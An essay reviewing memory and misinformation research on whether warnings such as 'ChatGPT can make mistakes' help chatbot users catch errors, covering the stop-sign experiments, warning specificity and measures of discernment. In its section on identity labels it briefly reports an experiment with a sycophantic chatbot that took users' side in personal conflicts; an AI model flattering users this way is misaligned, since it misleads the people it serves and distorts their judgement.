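# Why forewarnings fail against misinformation, and whether "AI can make mistakes" notices can work

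## What a forewarning is and what an AI error notice asks of its reader

A forewarning is advance notice that some information may be false. Psychologists have tested forewarnings on eyewitnesses, news readers and audiences of persuasive messages, usually to find out whether people resist misinformation (false information, whatever the motive behind it) better when they expect it. Makers of AI chatbots now use a similar warning, the AI error notice, which is a standing line near the chatbot's answers such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The notice is true, but whether it helps anybody is harder to say, because a lot has to happen between seeing the notice and making a better decision.

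Here is an invented case. A tenant asks a chatbot how to get a deposit back from a landlord. The answer runs to four clear paragraphs, and everything in them is right except one number: the landlord's deadline appears as 30 days, when the law allows only 14. Under the answer, in small grey type, is the error notice. For the notice to do the tenant any good:

1. The tenant has to see it.
2. The tenant has to apply it to this answer, and not just to chatbots in general.
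3. The tenant has to find the wrong number among dozens of correct statements.
4. The tenant has to act on the finding, for instance by writing to the landlord on day 15.

The notice's wording is the same whether the answer is flawless or entirely wrong, so it doesn't help with the third step. "Check important info" does recommend a search, but the tenant still has to decide what is important and where to look.

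Researchers on safety warnings use a similar chain. In *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*, Conzola and Wogalter (2001) followed a warning through attention, comprehension, beliefs and attitudes, motivation and finally compliance, and argued that processing can stall at any stage. Their chain has no stage for finding the hazard, and workplace warnings rarely need one, since a label on a drum of solvent is attached to the hazard itself. An AI error notice appears on every answer, but only some answers contain errors, so the reader has to find them. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a paper on AI disclaimers, adds that a disclaimer works only on people who treat it as relevant to the decision in front of them. It also raises the possibility that readers take "this may be inaccurate or incomplete" as a sign of the system's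 honesty, and so miss the caution.

Most people already know that chatbots make mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, while only 2% said it never does. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they check results at least some of the time. These are self-reports, so the real figure may well be lower. Another 11% figure covers people who said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts something they know. That habit would not help the tenant, because 30 days looks as plausible as 14. Kelley and colleagues also worry about errors that users cannot spot.

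### The stop-sign experiment

Much of the evidence on warnings and memory comes from experiments with three stages. People witness an event, get an account of it that contains a false detail, and then take a memory test. Loftus, Miller and Burns ran the best-known version on students at the University of Washington and reported it in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (1978).

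In their first experiment, 195 students watched 30 colour slides, about three seconds each, in which a red Datsun drives up to an intersection, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. About half of the students saw a stop sign at the intersection and the rest saw a yield sign. They then answered 20 questions about the slides. The seventeenth was whether another car had passed the Datsun "while it was stopped at the stop sign" or, for half of the students, at the yield sign. For 100 students, the question named the wrong sign. After 20 minutes with an unrelated story, the students looked at pairs of slides and tried to pick the one they had seen before. When the question had named the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% when it had named the wrong one. Guessing would have given about 50%.

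This drop in accuracy is the misinformation effect. The gap between 75% and 41% probably overstates it a little, because the better group had just read the correct sign in a question, and the reminder may have helped them. The paper's fifth experiment had a cleaner baseline. It used different slides (skis leaning against a tree, or a shovel) and compared people who read a false detail with people who read nothing about the object. Accuracy was 70.8% for those who read nothing about it and 55.3% for those who read the false detail.

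To test whether the students had remembered the right sign but chosen the other to please the experimenter, Loftus and colleagues gave another 90 people a final questionnaire. It explained that the earlier question might have assumed the wrong sign, and asked which sign they had seen and which they had read about. Seventeen people had taken in the misleading question and then picked the wrong slide. Only two of them (12%) now got both parts right. Most of the errors therefore remained even when people were told plainly that the information might have been false, although they were told this after the test, when they had already committed themselves to an answer.

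Newer work is less clear-cut on this point. *The misinformation effect* (Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, 2026) repeated one of the 1978 experiments online, using a car accident filmed in the video game Grand Theft Auto, and again found that misled people named the right sign less often. When people could bet points on four possible answers, which gave them a reason to report what they really remembered, the effect shrank but did not vanish. Obligingness therefore explains only part of the effect. The existence of the effect is about as well established as anything in the field. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* pools 480 studies with 59,079 participants and finds an average effect of 0.735 standard deviations. Results vary enormously between studies, and warnings given after the misinformation are among the things that reduce the effect.

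In 1978, Loftus and colleagues also varied when the misleading question came, in an experiment with 648 students. When it came right after the slides, 46% later chose the right sign. When it came just before the test, up to a week later, only 31.5% did. The usual explanation is that students failed at discrepancy detection, which means noticing that information conflicts with something one saw or knows. As the memory of a stop sign fades, the words "yield sign" stop conflicting with it. Unlike the students, who had seen the sign, the tenant never knew the deadline, and so has no memory that conflicts with the false number and can find the error only by checking another source.

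### Kinds of warning

A forewarning, also called a pre-warning, comes before the false information, while a post-warning comes after it, often just before a memory test or a decision. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025), a review of the misinformation effect, lists several other names for the two. In *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, Blank and Launay (2014) count as a post-warning any message that states or clearly implies that an earlier account contained or might have contained misinformation. An AI error notice is about as specific as the mildest wordings in their collection, which raise only the possibility of misinformation, as in "some of the information in the paragraph may have been inaccurate".

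The notice is harder to classify by timing because it is on the screen before the tenant types a question, while the tenant reads the answer, and afterwards. It could serve as both a pre-warning and a post-warning, but its actual role depends on when the tenant looks at it, if at all.

Inoculation combines a pre-warning with a weakened example of the coming argument or trick and a refutation of it, so that people practise on something easy first. An AI error notice contains no example to practise on.

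Source monitoring is working out where a remembered detail came from. A month later, the tenant may remember "30 days" but forget that it came from a chatbot. Continued influence is the use of information in reasoning after a person has learned that it is false. A tenant who has looked up the right deadline may still plan around the wrong one.

### Error notices and identity labels

An error notice such as "This may be wrong" is a claim about accuracy. People often lump such notices together with identity labels such as "This was made by AI", which state only that a machine wrote the text or is on the other end of the chat, and leave the reader to work out what that means for accuracy.

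Legal requirements have mostly been about disclosing that content comes from an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) argues that neither such notices nor the disclaimers about inaccurate answers that most providers have adopted are likely to do much, since users will probably click them away like cookie banners.

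There is good experimental evidence on identity labels, and it is discouraging. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among people who saw a prominent one. In every group, including the one without a label, 98 to 99% knew they had been talking to an AI, so the label gave almost nobody new information. Almost 30% of the unlabelled group misremembered seeing a label. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 participants discuss real personal conflicts with a chatbot that took their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on any measure.

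Neither experiment tested an error notice. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether "may make mistakes" would be similarly limited, and the survey by Kelley and colleagues gives some reason to think so, because most users already know this too. But knowing that chatbots sometimes make mistakes is much vaguer than knowing that one is talking to a chatbot, and a reminder could still prompt somebody to check at the right moment. Only trials of the notice itself can settle whether it does.

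### Doubting more and doubting better

Whether people become more doubtful is a poor measure for such trials, though it is the obvious one. An invented example shows why. A reader gets 100 answers from a chatbot, 5 of them are wrong, and checking an answer always exposes any error.

A reader has 100 AI answers, 5 of them wrong, and a general warning prompts the reader to check 20. The warning doesn't indicate which answers to check, so the 20 are a random draw and include 1 error on average. If the warning is replaced by flags on 10 particular answers, 4 of which are wrong, the reader checks those 10 instead. That set includes 4 errors and takes half the checking.

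| What the reader does | Answers checked | Errors reached (average) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks 20 at random | 20 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Checks 80 at random | 80 | 4 | 80% | 80% |
| Checks the 10 flagged answers | 10 | 4 | 80% | 6% |

The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that the reader checks (4 of 5 with the flag). The false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that the reader checks (6 of 95 with the flag). Response bias is the reader's overall readiness to suspect an answer, right or wrong. A sterner general warning might push the reader from 20 checks to 80, which would raise the hit rate to match the flag's but raise the false-alarm rate by just as much.

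That is general scepticism, which means lower belief in true and false items alike. Discernment is the ability to tell them apart, and in this example only the flag improves it. General scepticism has some value, since a reader who checks all 20 answers catches an error that a trusting reader would miss. But that reader also makes 19 unnecessary checks, and a reader who throws out all 20 answers without checking loses 19 good ones.

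Real data can look like the random rows of the table. In the pilot for the stop-sign study, misled people said "yes, I saw this" to 71% of the slides they had seen and 70% of the slides they had not. The hit rate alone would suggest a decent memory, but the nearly equal rates show no ability to tell the two signs apart. This was partly a result of the test's design. Most people said yes to whichever sign came up first, so the later experiments made participants choose between two slides.

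Subtracting one rate from the other can give a misleading measure of discernment. Higham, at the University of Southampton, warns against a common shortcut, the difference between people's average ratings of true and false items, because it mixes discernment with response bias. Suppose suspicion varies from answer to answer along a bell curve, and wrong answers look on average one standard deviation more suspicious than right ones. A reader who checks only answers at least two standard deviations more suspicious than the average right answer will check 16% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones, a difference of 14 points. If a warning lowers that threshold to half a standard deviation, the reader will check 69% of the wrong answers and 31% of the right ones. The difference nearly triples to 38 points, even though the reader is no better at telling wrong answers from right ones.

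Higham recommends measuring the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. In the calculation above, the area is 0.76 both before and after the warning, which means that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one 76% of the time. Some interventions do better on this type of test. A re-analysis of 33 inoculation experiments that van der Linden (2026) co-authored found that people got better at telling reliable from unreliable news without a rise in response bias.

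For AI advice, the corresponding goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that tried to measure it. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. A warning that produced only general scepticism would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Trust is a poor measure of either, because people can distrust a system and still follow its advice.

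The review also describes a disagreement about what counts as appropriate reliance. Ten of the studies score only the final decision, so a person who was already right counts as relying appropriately if the AI happened to agree. Another ten look only at cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's advice, and measure whether people switch when the AI is right and keep their own answer when it is wrong. The second method is the better test of judgement, but it requires a first answer, and 20 of the 22 studies had people commit to one before they saw any advice. The tenant asked the AI because they had no first answer.

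## How a warning could protect memory and judgement

A witness who is warned that "some of this may be wrong" learns nothing new about the accident. If the witness then answers more accurately, the warning must have changed their behaviour, such as how carefully they read the false account or how hard they searched their memory afterwards. Psychologists disagree about what changes, and their theories differ on when a warning will help.

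### Memories without labels

The source-monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out in *Source Monitoring*, starts from the idea that a memory is not labelled with its source. People infer the source when they remember, using whatever features come to mind. In an example from *Monitoring what is real*, somebody who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures will probably conclude that it was on the radio.

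Vividness and context are two of the main clues. Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia entry also titled *Source Monitoring*, explain that memories of real events usually have more visual detail and a clearer time and place than memories of imagined ones. But the two kinds overlap, since some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. Plausibility is another clue. *Source memory for advertisements* describes how a reader who has forgotten where a statement appeared may attribute it to a left-wing newspaper because it sounds left-wing. That guess is often right, but it goes wrong when a newspaper prints something that doesn't fit its usual politics.

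People make most of these judgements quickly and without much thought, but they can also check them more slowly. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, but then recalls that Frank was out of town that day. People do more of this checking when a mistake would have serious consequences, and a warning could work by prompting it. Some direct evidence for this comes from an earlier experiment by Echterhoff and colleagues, described in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* (Smołka and Rubínová, 2026). Warned witnesses took longer over questions about things the later account had mentioned, and they rated their memories of the real event as more vivid.

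Slow checking requires remembered details that distinguish the sources, however, so the framework predicts that a warning will do little for people who were distracted during the event and stored few details, or for people whose two sources resemble each other. In their own experiment, which bears on the second case, Smołka and Rubínová showed 309 people four videos of surveillance missions with a shared plot, then gave them a partly false report of the first mission. Some of the false details came from the other three missions and some were new. People resisted the new ones better, as the framework predicts. A general warning reduced errors on the recognition test but not when people had to recall the details unaided. Smołka and Rubínová suggest that the missions may have been too hard to tell apart, or that the warning may have been too weak to correct people's idea of what the test required.

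### What people think the test requires

The psychologist Hartmut Blank bases his account of warnings on that second suggestion. Higham, Blank and Luna give the fullest version in *Effects of Post-Warning Specificity on Memory Performance and Confidence*. In their example, a witness watches a video of a burglar stealing a wristwatch and then reads a summary in which the burglar steals a wallet.

An unwarned witness assumes that the video and the summary agree. When asked what the burglar stole, the witness searches memory for one detail, finds "wallet", recognises it as familiar and accepts it. The witness sees no reason to ask whether the wallet came from the video or the summary, because if the two agree, the answer is the same either way. Higham and colleagues call this strategy search-and-accept. It is sensible most of the time, since two accounts of one event usually agree.

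A warning undermines the assumption, and the witness now has a harder job:

1. Search for two details that may conflict.
2. Work out where each one came from.
3. Report the one from the video.

This is called search-and-discriminate. Its second step is source monitoring, so the two theories are compatible. Blank's account also explains why people who could tell their sources apart often don't try until someone gives them a reason to.

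It also explains how a warning can fail. Suppose the warned witness searches their memory and finds only "wallet". The warning was general, so the witness knows that the summary contained some false details, but not how many or which questions they affect. A witness who thinks there were only a few may assume that any contradiction would have come to mind, and conclude that this question is safe. The witness then skips the source check and confidently answers "wallet", despite having understood and believed the warning. A warning about that particular question would have given the witness a reason to keep searching. Higham and colleagues found that warnings about specific questions removed the misinformation effect, while a general warning did not.

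People often seem to recall only one of two conflicting details. In *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments*, Belli, Lindsay and colleagues (1994) showed 72 students slides in which, for example, a man put a calculator under a hammer in a toolbox. The students then read a narrative with two false details, such as a screwdriver in place of the hammer. Before the test, which came 12 minutes after the slides ended, the experimenters explained that the narrative was mostly accurate but conflicted with the slides on some points. They asked the students to write down both details whenever two came to mind, without worrying about which came from where. Despite these clear instructions, only 36 of the 144 answers about the contradicted objects included both details, while 64 gave only the false detail and 12 gave only the true one.

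### What happens to the original memory

The students in that experiment also recalled the true detail less often when the narrative had contradicted it (36.8%) than when it had not (47.2%). Confusion about the task can't easily explain the gap, because all the students knew to look for two details.

Lucky guesses could account for about half of the gap. Belli and colleagues gave the same test to 36 students who had never seen the critical objects, to estimate how often guesses would be right by luck. The figure was 7.8% for objects that the narrative had left vague and 2.8% for objects with a false detail, where students could write the false detail down and had less need to guess. But when Belli and colleagues dropped the two objects that attracted most of the lucky guesses, along with two that hardly anyone recalled, the gap remained (36.5% against 49.0%). This suggests that the false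 detail impaired the original memory, or at least people's access to it.

The early explanation was that the false detail overwrites the true one in memory. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) recall that this idea bothered people because it challenged the textbook view of stored memories. If so, no post-warning, however specific, could bring back the original once a person had absorbed the false detail. Only a pre-warning could help, by making the person less likely to absorb it.

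Overwriting is probably wrong as a general account of how misinformation affects memory. Blank, Rutter and Armstrong (2018), in *Enlightenment beats prejudice*, summarise three experiments by Oeberst and Blank, who misled people, tested them to confirm the misinformation effect, explained the deception and tested them again. The effect disappeared each time, in one case after five weeks. If the false details had erased the originals, an explanation could not have restored them. Researchers still dispute a narrower version, in which recalling a memory opens it to rewriting for a while. Chan and LaPaglia argue for this version, and Higham and colleagues describe their experiments, in which false details impaired memory only if people had recalled the original shortly before reading them.

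The main alternative is that the original memory survives, but the newer detail comes to mind more easily and gets in the way. If so, a post-warning can work if it makes people search past the first thing they think of. Some evidence comes from tests that leave out the false detail, so that a misled student has to choose between the hammer and, say, a wrench. In tests soon after the event, misled people have mostly done as well as everybody else, but Belli and colleagues cite a study in which they took longer to choose the right object. We would expect this delay if the memory was still there but harder to find.

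Scores can also rise without anybody remembering more. McCloskey and Zaragoza pointed out in 1985 that a misinformation effect doesn't require any loss of memory. Suppose 100 witnesses saw a hammer and later have to choose between a hammer and a screwdriver. If 40 remember the hammer and the other 60 guess, half of them correctly, accuracy is 70%. Now suppose all 100 read about a screwdriver before choosing, and 30 of the 60 who don't remember the tool remember reading this and choose the screwdriver. The other 30 guess, 15 correctly, and accuracy falls to 55% although nobody has forgotten anything.

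If a warning persuades the 30 who chose the screwdriver to ignore the narrative, they go back to guessing and accuracy returns to 70%. If they infer instead that the narrative's tool is wrong and choose the other, accuracy reaches 85%, higher than for witnesses who were never misled. A higher score on a two-choice test is therefore weak evidence that a warning has recovered a memory. Recall tests are more informative because people have to produce the right answer themselves.

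A warning may also make people report a detail only when they are surer of it. They would then report fewer false details but also fewer true ones, just as a reader who doubts every chatbot answer equally would accept fewer answers of both kinds. Echterhoff and colleagues found that warned witnesses rejected some correct details because the discredited account had mentioned them, which they called the tainted truth effect. Blank and Launay looked for similar losses in experiments that directly compared warned and unwarned groups.

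| Average across experiments | No warning | Post-warning |
|---|---|---|
| True detail reported, misled items | 51.5% | 63.3% |
| True detail reported, control items | 74.7% | 71.4% |
| False detail reported, misled items | 42.3% | 28.5% |
| False detail reported, control items | 17.7% | 19.5% |

The warnings raised scores by 11.8 points where people had read a false detail and lowered them by 3.3 points where they had not, though that drop was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The bottom row is also evidence against the idea that the warnings made people apply a stricter standard. With a stricter standard, people should have reported fewer wrong details on the control items too, but they reported slightly more. These averages may understate the harm, however, because the tainted truth effect concerns true details that the later account repeated, and that account often mentions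 control items only vaguely.

Blank and colleagues tested for overcorrection more directly. They had 64 people read two men's dating profiles. Just before the memory test, the researchers gave one of the men a made-up occupation, either vicar or builder, which pulled people's answers towards the stereotype. A week later, half of the participants learned that the occupation was invented, and their accuracy for that man rose to match their accuracy for the man without a label. If they had overcorrected by leaning away from the stereotype, they would have done worse on questions where the stereotypical answer was correct, and there was no sign of that. This group had only 32 people, though, so the test could have missed a modest overcorrection.

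### Belief when there is nothing to remember

Witnesses can compare a false account with their own memory of the event. Newspaper readers usually have no such memory, and neither does the tenant using the chatbot, so they have to decide whether to believe what they read.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people believe a statement as they understand it, and reject it only afterwards, with effort. Philosophers call this the Spinozan view. *Belief* contrasts it with the Cartesian view that people can understand a statement without believing it, and that accepting it takes as much effort as rejecting it. Mandelbaum (2014) defends a strong Spinozan position, that people generally believe what they hear even when they know it is false, because their background knowledge has no influence at first. If so, a warning given beforehand can only encourage people to reject the statement after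 they have believed it, which a tired or distracted reader may never do.

In Gilbert's best-known experiment, people learned the supposed meanings of Hopi words. After each statement they saw whether it was true or false, and sometimes a second task interrupted them at that moment. The interruption made them more likely to remember false statements as true, but no more likely to remember true ones as false. This would be expected if people believe a statement first and need extra effort to reject it.

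Nobody could judge how plausible the statements were. Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) object in *Plausibility matters* that most real-life claims seem more or less plausible even when they are new. *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions* (Vorms, Harris and Hahn, 2019) repeated the Hopi experiment with claims about the real world. People mistook false claims for true more often than the reverse when the claims were plausible, but did the opposite when they were implausible. People who had lost track of whether a claim was true may have relied on how likely it sounded. If so, the original result may be weak evidence for automatic belief.

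I think this is a good reply to the strong Spinozan claim, but it doesn't help the tenant much, because the false deadline is plausible.

 

Under Timothy Levine's milder truth-default theory, people presume that others are honest and begin to doubt only when something triggers suspicion, such as a motive to lie, a clash with known facts or a warning from a third party. On this theory, a warning can work before any false belief forms if it makes people suspicious of the message in front of them. But the theory is about lying, and a chatbot that misstates a deadline has no obvious motive to lie, so one of the usual triggers is missing.

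A warning before a persuasive message may also give people time to prepare counterarguments, though this helps more against an opinion than against a wrong number.

### Conditions that experiments can test

The theories disagree about mechanisms, but between them they imply five conditions under which a warning should help. Experimenters can vary each one.

1. The person pays attention when the false information arrives. Distraction weakens the details that people later use to identify a source, and on Gilbert's view it also prevents them from rejecting what they have just read. A pre-warning should therefore do less for people who are busy with something else.
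2. The false information conflicts with something the person can notice, such as a memory, a known fact or another part of the text. Warnings should do least against plausible errors on unfamiliar subjects.
3. The right answer is within reach, in memory or in a source that the person can consult. Without it, a warned person can drop the false detail but has only a guess to put in its place.
4. The person can tell the sources apart. A warning about one source is hard to use when its details feel the same as everybody else's, as with the four surveillance missions. For AI answers, this depends on whether people remember that a detail came from an AI at all.
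5. The person has a motive to check. Johnson and Mitchell expect more careful checking when mistakes are costly. Higham and colleagues add that a warning works only so far as people's sense of their own risk of error matches the real risk, so somebody who expects one mistake in a hundred answers will probably stop searching too soon if the true figure is one in ten.

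## Memory experiments on what the warning says

Warnings range from a vague remark that an account may contain errors to a correction of one particular detail. The largest review of the evidence found no clear difference in how well witnesses did with each, but a later experiment found a big one. A correction should help witnesses more, because it leaves them less to work out.

Blank and Launay's review covers experiments in which people got a single post-warning immediately before the memory test. A warning at that point can change only how people remember and answer, since they have already read the false account. The search ended in May 2013 and found 25 papers with 155 effect sizes, each measuring how strongly false information affected one group of people. The participants were students in 22 of the papers and children in the other three.

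Blank and Launay sorted the warnings into four levels of specificity:

| Level | What the witness learns | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | The account may contain errors | An inexperienced police cadet wrote the report, so parts of it "may have been inaccurate" | 7 |
| Presence | The account does contain errors | Some items in the earlier questions "were not in the slides you saw" | 13 |
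| Logic of opposition | The account never gives the right answer to a test question | None of the correct answers "was mentioned in the story" | 5 |
| Identification | Which detail is false | "the woman did NOT have any cereal with her breakfast" | 2 |

The examples come from experiments by Greene, Flynn and Loftus (1982), Zaragoza and Lane (1994), Lindsay (1990) and Wright (1993). The last column adds up to 27 because two papers cover more than one level. Even the police cadet warning was about one paragraph that people had just read. An AI error notice is vaguer because it covers every answer the chatbot gives.

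### How much the average warning helps

Blank and Launay measured the misinformation effect with odds ratios. In their example, 80% of people who read nothing false answer correctly, so their odds of a correct answer are 80 to 20, or 4. Among people who read a false detail, 60% answer correctly, so their odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Dividing 4 by 1.5 gives an odds ratio of 2.67. An odds ratio of 1 means the false detail had no effect, and anything above 3 is considered large by convention.

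The best evidence comes from experiments that had both a warned and an unwarned group. In 19 comparisons of memory for the original details, the odds ratio was 3.40 without a warning and 1.47 with one. In 43 comparisons of how often people reported the false details or chose them on a test, it was 4.84 without a warning and 2.10 with one. Both differences were far too large to be due to chance.

Blank and Launay describe this as a reduction to 43% of the original effect, because 1.47 ÷ 3.40 and 2.10 ÷ 4.84 both come to 0.43. This ratio of odds ratios is easy to misread because an odds ratio of 1, not 0, means no effect. If a warning removed the effect completely, the odds ratio would fall from 3.40 to 1, and the same division would give 29%, as if more than a quarter of the effect remained.

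Taking logarithms solves the problem, because the logarithm of 1 is 0:

- Original details: ln 1.47 ÷ ln 3.40 = 0.385 ÷ 1.224 = 0.31
- False details: ln 2.10 ÷ ln 4.84 = 0.742 ÷ 1.577 = 0.47

On the log scale, about 31% of the effect on true details remains after a warning, and about 47% of the effect on false ones. Plain percentages give a third result, with about 35% of the effect remaining for true details and 37% for false ones. In the averages from the last section, the gap between misled and control performance shrank from 23.2 to 8.1 points for true details and from 24.6 to 9.1 points for false ones. Those averages cover only 16 comparisons for true details and 25 for false ones.

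| Share of the effect that remains | True details | False details |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of odds ratios | 43% | 43% |
| Ratio of log odds ratios | 31% | 47% |
| Ratio of percentage-point gaps | 35% | 37% |

By any of these measures, the average warning removed more than half of the effect, which is a good result for a sentence or two of instructions, but neither effect disappeared.

The average also covers very different results. When Christiaansen and Ochalek (1983) told misled students that an account contained errors, 95% chose the right answer, the same as in the control group, compared with 41% of misled students who weren't warned. When Paterson, Kemp and Ng (2011) warned people that a fellow witness might have been wrong, their reports a week later included 28% of the false details, compared with 22% for people who weren't warned. Blank and Launay pooled the studies with a fixed-effect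 model, which assumes that they all estimate one true effect. With results this far apart, the real uncertainty about the average is probably larger than they calculated.

### Whether more exact warnings do better

Blank and Launay compared how much of the misinformation effect remained after warnings at each level of specificity. For true details, the levels did not differ significantly (p = 0.28, meaning chance alone would produce differences this large about 28% of the time). For false details, they did (p = 0.011), but the difference was no longer significant without one unusual study (p = 0.15).

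In the unusual study by Principe and colleagues (2010), children aged 3 to 6 overheard a false rumour from adults or picked it up from classmates. A week later, at least 90% of the unwarned children in every group repeated the rumour. So did 55% to 96% of the warned children, who had received the strong "logic of opposition" warning. Including these children made that level of warning look much weaker than it was for students.

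A non-significant difference does not show that vague warnings work as well as exact ones. With the rumour study excluded, warnings that misinformation was merely possible did somewhat worse than the others, and Blank and Launay think some of their comparisons had too little data to detect a real difference. Data were especially limited at the identification level, which had only two papers with very different results.

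Wright's experiment had roughly 100 students in each group. Without a warning, 51% of the misled students chose the true detail on the test and 43% chose the false one. After a warning that named the false detail, 81% chose the true one and nobody chose the false one. Students who had read nothing false scored 86%, so the warning almost eliminated the effect of the misinformation.

The other paper was by Eakin, Schreiber and Sergent-Marshall (2003), who also named the false detail but had students recall the true one instead of choosing it from a list. In their second experiment, misled students recalled 40% of the true details, compared with 68% for details that nobody had contradicted. In six other comparisons, misled students scored 7 to 17 percentage points lower. But when other students chose from a list that omitted the false detail, misled and control performance was almost identical,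 at 69% and 68%.

This fits the idea from the last section that the true detail survives in memory but the false one blocks it. Ruling out the false detail is nearly enough when the test shows the true one, but helps much less when people have to recall it themselves. Blank and Launay found a similar pattern across the whole collection. After a warning, the odds ratio for endorsing false details was 4.11 on recall tests and 1.64 on recognition tests, and the gap remained significant without the rumour study. They treat this result cautiously because they ran many such comparisons, and one may have been significant by chance.

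### Warnings about particular questions

Higham and colleagues told students which test questions involved a false detail, but not what the detail was. None of the four levels covers this kind of warning.

In the first experiment, 48 students saw 15 photographs of a staged murder for eight seconds each. After each photograph, they read a short description containing one false detail, such as a bungalow in place of a two-storey house. They then did Sudoku for ten minutes and answered 30 questions with two possible answers each. Half of the questions were about details the descriptions had got wrong. The other half were about details the descriptions had left out or mentioned only in general terms ("building").

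All 48 students read a general warning that the descriptions "contained some inaccurate details" and that they should answer from the photographs. For 24 of them, the questions were also printed in two colours. Red meant a description had misinformed them about the detail in that question, and green meant it had not.

| Correct answers | General warning only | General warning and colours |
|---|---|---|
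| Questions without a false detail | 78% | 75% |
| Questions with a false detail | 59% | 71% |
| *where the student had noticed the contradiction* | 90% | 95% |
| *where the student had not noticed it* | 39% | 58% |

With only the general warning, false details lowered students' scores by 19 points. With the colours added, the drop was 4 points and was not significant.

The last two rows are based on a final question, in which students ticked the items where they had noticed a contradiction between photograph and description. Both groups ticked 38% of the real contradictions. On the other 62%, students with only the general warning did worse than chance because they preferred the false detail. They were also about as confident in their wrong answers to these questions as in their right ones (68% and 69%), even though they had read a clear statement minutes earlier that the descriptions contained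 errors. The colours raised accuracy on unnoticed contradictions to 58%, still well below the 75% for green questions.

Noticing the contradiction seems to contribute to accuracy, but it doesn't account for all of the difference between 90% and 39%. People who remember the photograph well are more likely to notice a contradiction, and would do better on the question anyway. Higham and colleagues checked this by comparing the 30 questions. How well students remembered a detail when nobody had contradicted it explained 52% of the variation in accuracy on misled questions, and how often they noticed the contradiction explained another 11%.

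Because the test offered two choices, students could also get a red question right just by ruling out the detail they remembered from the description. Higham and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 44 new students had to write their answers.

| Details that students wrote down | General warning only | General warning and colours |
|---|---|---|
| True detail, questions without a false detail | 40% | 39% |
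| True detail, questions with a false detail | 38% | 47% |
| False detail, questions without a false detail | 8% | 9% |
| False detail, questions with a false detail | 25% | 13% |

The colours again cut the number of false details. Students who saw them still gave slightly more false details on red questions (13% against 9%), but the difference was not significant. Surprisingly, these students also recalled the true detail more often on red questions than on green ones. Higham and colleagues think the red print made them search their memories for longer.

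However, the red print seems to have made answers more exact without making more of them correct. Higham and colleagues counted answers such as "house" separately, because they were correct but less exact than "two-storey house". In the group with the colours, these less exact answers made up 25% of answers to green questions and 15% of answers to red ones. Including them brings the total of correct answers to 64% for green questions and 62% for red.

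A general warning left a large effect in place, but neither experiment had an unwarned group, so the students might have done even worse with no warning. Each group also had only 22 to 24 people.

### Why the review and the experiment disagree

The main reason is probably that they tested different things. Three of Blank and Launay's four levels concern the account as a whole, so moving up them makes the warning firmer without locating the error. A witness told that an account definitely contains errors knows a little more than one told that it might, but still doesn't know which answers to doubt. Only the identification level locates the error, and seven of its eight estimates for true details came from Eakin and colleagues, whose students were struggling with blocked memories.

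On the narrower question of whether it helps to know where the error is, Higham and colleagues' experiment is better evidence than Blank and Launay's review, even though it is smaller. Higham and colleagues gave the two groups the same photographs, descriptions and questions and changed only the colours. Blank and Launay had to compare warnings from different laboratories, which used different events, delays and tests. Any of these differences could hide a benefit of specific warnings or make one appear where none exists.

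The general warning's poor result in the first Higham experiment is harder to explain, because similar warnings have sometimes removed the effect completely. Higham and colleagues attribute it to the many contradictions that students failed to notice. The timing may also have contributed, since each description came straight after its photograph and the two could easily have merged in memory. By contrast, Christiaansen and Ochalek's students, who did well after a general warning, encountered the false account one to four days after the event.

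### When the sources are hard to tell apart

In Lindsay's 1990 experiment, all the students received the "logic of opposition" warning, so they knew that anything they remembered from the story was a wrong answer. Lindsay varied how easily they could distinguish their memories of the story from their memories of the event.

One group of 68 students got the story shortly after the event and took the test days later. They gave the false detail in 27% of their answers about items the story had misled them on, compared with 9% for other items. Another 68 students got the story days after the event and took the test soon afterwards, and their figures were 13% and 10%. Both groups had the same unambiguous instructions, but students were much less able to follow them when the event and the story were similar sources.

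Even in the second group, where the sources were distinct, students recalled the true detail less often for misled items (39%) than for the others (48%). They had learned to leave out the false answer but did not always remember the true one.

Smołka and Rubínová made the sources even harder to separate by using four similar surveillance missions and a partly false report of the first. Their warning's wording resembled an AI error notice. It began "People's reports of events can sometimes include mistakes" and then asked people to rely on their own memory of the first mission. It stayed on screen for at least ten seconds, and people had to confirm that they had read it.

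The warning reduced errors only on the multiple-choice test. Among the 298 people in the analysis, it helped only with entirely new false details, of which people chose about 25% without the warning and 16% with it. For false details taken from the other three missions, the figures were 17% and 16%, which is no real change. This would be expected if the warning made people ask whether they had seen a detail at all, since they had seen the details from the other missions.

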